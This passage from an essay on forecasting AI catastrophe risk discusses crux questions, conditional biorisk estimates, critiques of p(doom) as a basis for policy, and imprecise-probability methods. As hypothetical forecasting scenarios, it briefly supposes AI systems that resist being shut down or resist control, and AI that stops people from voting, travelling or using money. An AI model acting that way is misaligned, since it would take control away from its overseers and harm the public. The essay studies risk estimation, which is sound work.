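*D* is zero if the answer leaves the estimate unchanged, and it grows the further the estimate moves. Because the formula weights each movement by its probability, a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen may be worth little. Dividing a question's value by the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will occur gives a percentage of the maximum. For the concerned group at 20%, the imaginary warning sign with a Bayes factor of 5 would score about 15%. In the adversarial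 collaboration, the best question scored 5% for the typical concerned participant and 10% for the typical sceptic.

Eight sceptical superforecasters compared questions from the interviews with popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). This probably overstates the method's advantage, because the same eight people's quick forecasts had helped to choose the interview questions, while the popular ones were chosen only for having the most users.

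One person can also dominate the average of eight people's scores. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It scored 3.6% on average, mainly because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Several warnings together would move the sceptics further. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four events, including AI unintentionally killing over a million people without an effective response. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, which is still below the 17% average at which the study's concerned experts started.

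### When a predicted capability arrived early

Experts in one study gave a higher estimate of biological risk when asked to assume that one of these conditions had been met. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that, by early 2026, AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

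Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists.

The forecast of the capability was therefore wrong by years, and the experts had already said how such an error should change their estimate of the risk. Going by the medians, an expert who had said 0.3% should now say about 1.5%. Someone who still says 0.3% needs a reason that wasn't already reflected in the 1.5%, such as new safeguards. The experts thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

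The early result tests only the forecast of what AI can do, so it doesn't show that 1.5% is correct. The fivefold effect on risk is still a judgment, and one year without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish the two figures. But most disputes about extinction don't allow even this partial check, because few people have written down how their estimate depends on a test that somebody can run.

### The first answers from the collaboration

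Most of the collaboration's questions run until 2030, and many can resolve as no only at the deadline. The mathematics question asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem. AI met that condition early by solving a Millennium problem in September 2026.

The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. But it should barely affect anyone's estimate of catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% after a yes and 0.1% after a no, and the concerned group's was slightly lower after a yes than after a no. The olympiad result in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, had favoured the experts.

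Another question is whether AI will beat a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. The concerned group put the chance at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. Given how well bots now do against professional forecasters, a yes looks much more likely than either group thought. That result would favour the concerned group by 1.7 to 1, but it would also barely change their estimates of catastrophe.

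### Committing before the answer is known

A crux works only if both sides say beforehand how each answer would change their estimates. Otherwise a sceptic can dismiss a warning sign as harmless after it appears, and a pessimist can say that its absence proves nothing.

Even sincere commitments may be unstable. One of the collaboration's questions described two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes on the question, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people thought such disasters would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered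 their estimates substantially during the project because of growing political attention to AI.

Writing the numbers down can at least expose a contradiction. One sceptic first put the risk at one in 100 million and said there was about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change that estimate, almost certainly upwards. But an estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later, so the sceptic realised that theirs must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

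A usable commitment needs the probability of a yes, the probability of catastrophe after a yes and after a no, and an agreed description of what counts as a yes. Without that description, a pessimist asked about an AI that resists being shut down may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a technicality in a laboratory test. The collaboration's participants estimated the risk of catastrophe only for a yes, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the estimates for a no from those answers. Both groups thought a no more likely on most of the questions, so the commitments they are most likely to need in 2030 were calculated for them.

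## Whether to state a single probability at all

Every test so far has started from a forecaster's probability of catastrophe. Some researchers think governments shouldn't use that number, and others want to replace it with a format that shows how much the forecaster doesn't know.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* against basing policy on such a probability. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification that reasonable people could not reject. If it limited the open release of AI models because of an estimated 10% risk of extinction, the people who lost out could ask how the estimate was made. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, or to companies relying on the results.

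### Three possible grounds for a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to answer that question. The forecaster can point to past cases, derive the number from a reliable theory, or show a record of good judgment.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare someone with, which is accurate enough for their business. For AI, people have tried the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

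Theory can help estimate the risk of an event nobody has observed, such as an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Scientists can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates, based on guesses about the brain, of how much computing power human-level AI would need. Even if those guesses were right, the estimates wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

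Estimates of extinction risk therefore depend on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart. Participants' written explanations were mostly speculation about what an AI might do, and their accuracy on short-term questions didn't show which group to believe.

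Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts such records would need to contain to reveal a habit of overestimating rare risks. In their example, forecaster F always reports the true chance of an event, and G does the same except that G reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that F had the better log score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the habit is "empirically undetectable".

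That claim is too strong. F and G differ only on events with a chance below 1%, so most of those forecasts don't help tell them apart. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of them would concern such rare events. A grader who looks only at the low forecasts can detect a gross exaggeration from even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas at least one would happen 95% of the time if 1% were right. So graders can detect a forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare risks in general, but not one who exaggerates only the risk of extinction by AI.

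Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Scoring may also raise the estimates. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.001%, 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.34%, even though the middle value is 0.01%. But the average is also the right number for calculating expected deaths, so this is hardly a bias. If nobody can collect the score after extinction, forecasters have an incentive to report a lower probability.

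They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

### Which replies answer the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are unreliable at present, though they accept that this could change. Some critics have replied instead to a claim they don't make, that it makes no sense to give probabilities to events that can't be repeated, such as a particular election. The blogger Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite and largely agree with. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. But someone can accept that theory in full and still doubt that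 a government should act on a number nobody can justify.

Alexander has also named a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that ignorance makes AI safe, but they do tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". A reader commenting on their essay asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they could know this. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

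This reply answers the argument, because uncertainty about the risk undermines confident advice against restrictions as much as confident advice for them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by the two, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their wider view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which is itself a choice of reference class.

Another reply is that every decision implies something about the risk, even if nobody states a number. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth. If each life counts as $2.2 million, the rate that AIRO uses, and the current risk is *p*, the rule is worth

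0.1 × *p* × 800 million × $2.2 million = *p* × $176 trillion.

A rule that costs $10 billion is worth having if the risk is above about 0.006%. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% both justify the rule, so nobody has to choose between them. A rule that costs $1 trillion is worth having only if the risk is above 0.57%, and a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

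Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that the government may reject the rule for a different reason, because it can't justify the burden to the people who would bear it. That position is consistent, but it depends on a principle about legitimate government and would hold even if the true risk were high. Its drawback, which they acknowledge in their opening paragraph, is that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late".

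*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to use a threshold instead of an exact estimate. It argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. A 1% chance of this is easier to defend than a 1% chance of extinction, because it requires only that such technology might arrive and that we would be unsure of surviving it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the research and any precautions worth taking regardless of this risk, but for burdensome restrictions they would still ask how large the risk is.

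In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, defends numerical estimates because they expose disagreements that words hide. He cites a test in which 23 NATO officers gave very different meanings to phrases such as "very unlikely". People can still describe the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label, but because she stated it, everyone could see what she meant by optimism.

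Stating numbers can also make a contradiction visible. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the conflict, and nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called both events "very unlikely".

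This is a good reason to state probabilities, but it is mostly a reply to people who want to keep them out of the debate altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain how they reached their estimates, not to stop publishing them, and they ask governments to ignore surveys that only report averages.

Hickman's example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine bears more directly on policy. Metaculus forecasters gave the invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. A government could have used that forecast, but unlike forecasts of extinction, it concerned an event only weeks away and came from forecasters with a record on similar questions.

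### A die with three unseen sides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes stating two other numbers alongside the probability. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks readers to imagine that they have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the other three.

Three sides of a six-sided die are visible. One has a star and two are blank. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. The two blank sides count against a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance about the hidden sides. Someone who judges by the three visible sides would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

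An expert can describe a risk in the same way with three numbers that add up to 1, written [*C*, *N*, *I*]: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

The same probability can come from very different evidence:

| Case | [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
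| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| An expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert who knows almost nothing | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

Two experts with very different evidence would both answer "25%" if asked for a p(doom). One is like someone who has seen every side of a four-sided die and found a star on one of them. The other has a little evidence against catastrophe, a third as much in favour, and no idea what the rest of the evidence would show.

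The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, so it can give strange results. If the only visible side of the die had a star, *N* would be zero and the formula would give a 100% chance of rolling a star, even though five sides were unknown. Assuming instead that each unseen side is equally likely to be a star or a blank gives 42% for Lohn's die, and the same method raises the estimate of the expert who knows almost nothing from 25% to 49.9%. The three numbers therefore don't determine a probability until someone decides how to treat the ignorance.

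Lohn applies the method to the adversarial collaboration, whose two groups started with median estimates of 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doubts that this describes the two groups. The concerned group cited less intelligent species that had died out, which suggests that they saw more evidence for catastrophe than the sceptics did.

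Combining experts is harder. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or confidence that nothing will happen:

| What the remainder means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in safety | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence in safety | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

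In the first row, each expert gives a separate reason to worry and no reassurance, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8. In the other rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight on which they conflict. Dempster's rule discards this conflicting weight and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflicting weight as ignorance.

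Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the rules can give such varied and sometimes strange results. The 4.2% is what Bayes' rule would give someone who started at 50% and found both experts' estimates reassuring. Someone who started at 1% would find the same estimates alarming and end at 81%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of averaging, which gives 17% if each expert's remaining probability means confidence in safety.

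### Ranges and how to grade them

A forecaster can also express ignorance by giving a range of probabilities. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask what it means to say that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 30%. On one common interpretation, the forecaster finds every probability in the range reasonable and has no basis for preferring one to another.

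For someone who states a range of probabilities, an action is clearly better than its alternative only if it is better at every probability in the range. The $1 trillion rule, which breaks even at a risk of 0.57%, would pass for someone whose range is 1% to 5% and fail for someone whose range is 0.01% to 0.1%. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 10% would be describing their ignorance accurately but couldn't say whether to adopt the rule, which a government would still have to decide.

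Ranges are hard to score even when the event resolves. Rain tomorrow wouldn't reveal whether its probability had been between 20% and 30%, and a rule that rewarded forecasters for including the right probability would always reward "0 to 100%". The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities, meaning that a forecaster's honest probability is their uniquely best report. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows that no rule that gives a single number as its score is strictly proper for ranges.

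The Brier score illustrates the difficulty. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is exactly *p*, and says so, expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at 20%, 0.1875 at 25% and 0.21 at 30%. Suppose a grader also accepts "20% to 30%" as a report, with one penalty if it rains and another if it doesn't. To keep a forecaster with that range from saying "20%" or "30%" instead, the expected penalty must be at most 0.16 if the chance is 20% and at most 0.21 if it is 30%. Penalties of 0.56 for rain and 0.06 for a dry day meet both limits exactly. But a forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 25% then expects a penalty of only 0.185 for reporting the range, and so does better by reporting the range than by saying "25%".

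With those penalties, however, someone who believes the chance is exactly 25% expects a penalty of 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.185 for reporting the range and 0.1875 for reporting 25%, so they do better by pretending to be unsure. If the grader raises the penalties for reporting the range to prevent this, a forecaster whose belief really is a range has a reason to pretend to be precise.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a rule can avoid both problems only by giving every report the same score, which would make it useless. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and that a set of probabilities represents them better than a single one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that this kind of impossibility means nobody can keep both views.

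Singh and colleagues found a way round the result by involving the person who will use the forecast. In a simplified version, the user tosses a coin, acts on the lower end of the reported range if it lands heads or the upper end if it lands tails, and scores the forecaster on that end. A forecaster who is willing to judge the heads case by the lower end of their own range, and the tails case by the upper end, does best by reporting both ends honestly. The toss matters because a forecaster who knew in advance that the user would take the midpoint could report only the midpoint. The full method chooses at random among many ways of weighting the range and rewards the forecaster according to how well the resulting decision turns out. It still needs an outcome, so it can't be used for extinction.

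### What the extra numbers are good for

These formats make a forecaster more candid about ignorance, but they don't make the estimate more accurate. If someone rolled Lohn's die thousands of times, a star would come up about one, two, three or four times in six. A Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6 are consistent with all four results, while a probability of 1/3 is consistent with only one, so the range is safer because it commits the forecaster to less.

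Lohn accepts that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' Belief and Plausibility estimates as of their probabilities. These estimates may be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But he thinks people may sometimes find it easier to judge the evidence than the outcome, and his main aim is to communicate risk better. Plausibility needs particular care, because it is high for any danger that nobody has evidence against. Narayanan and Kapoor give an alien landing within ten years as an example of an unsupported forecast. An expert who claimed total ignorance about aliens would have to give that landing a Plausibility of 100%.

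Knowing how ignorant a forecaster is can still change what a government should do. Suppose someone can look at one of the unseen sides of Lohn's die before betting. A star would raise the probability from 33% to 50%, and a blank would lower it to 25%. If the die instead had two stars and no unseen sides, the probability would also be 33%, but looking could not change it. A 25% estimate of catastrophe risk based mostly on ignorance is therefore a better reason to pay for research than a 25% estimate that no research could change. Forecasters can also convey this with ordinary probabilities, by saying how far they would move their estimate after each possible answer to a near-term question. People can later check whether they did.

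Harford raises a different objection, which would apply even to an accurate probability. He retells a story, from a 1996 book on strategy, about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin discussing how to regulate AI or how to stop it from killing everyone. A government that knew the probability was 5% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for AI systems that resist control.

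A single total also hides the forecaster's assumptions about how people will respond to the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point with asteroids. If everyone were certain that we would divert any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of extinction from one at about zero, but cancelling the defences for that reason would be a mistake. Likewise, a forecaster may give a low p(doom) because they think AI is safe, or because they expect governments and companies to work hard at making it safe.

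Forecasts conditional on a policy avoid much of this trouble. The experts who estimated the risk of a man-made epidemic with and without safeguards may have been wrong about both figures, but they gave governments specific measures to discuss.
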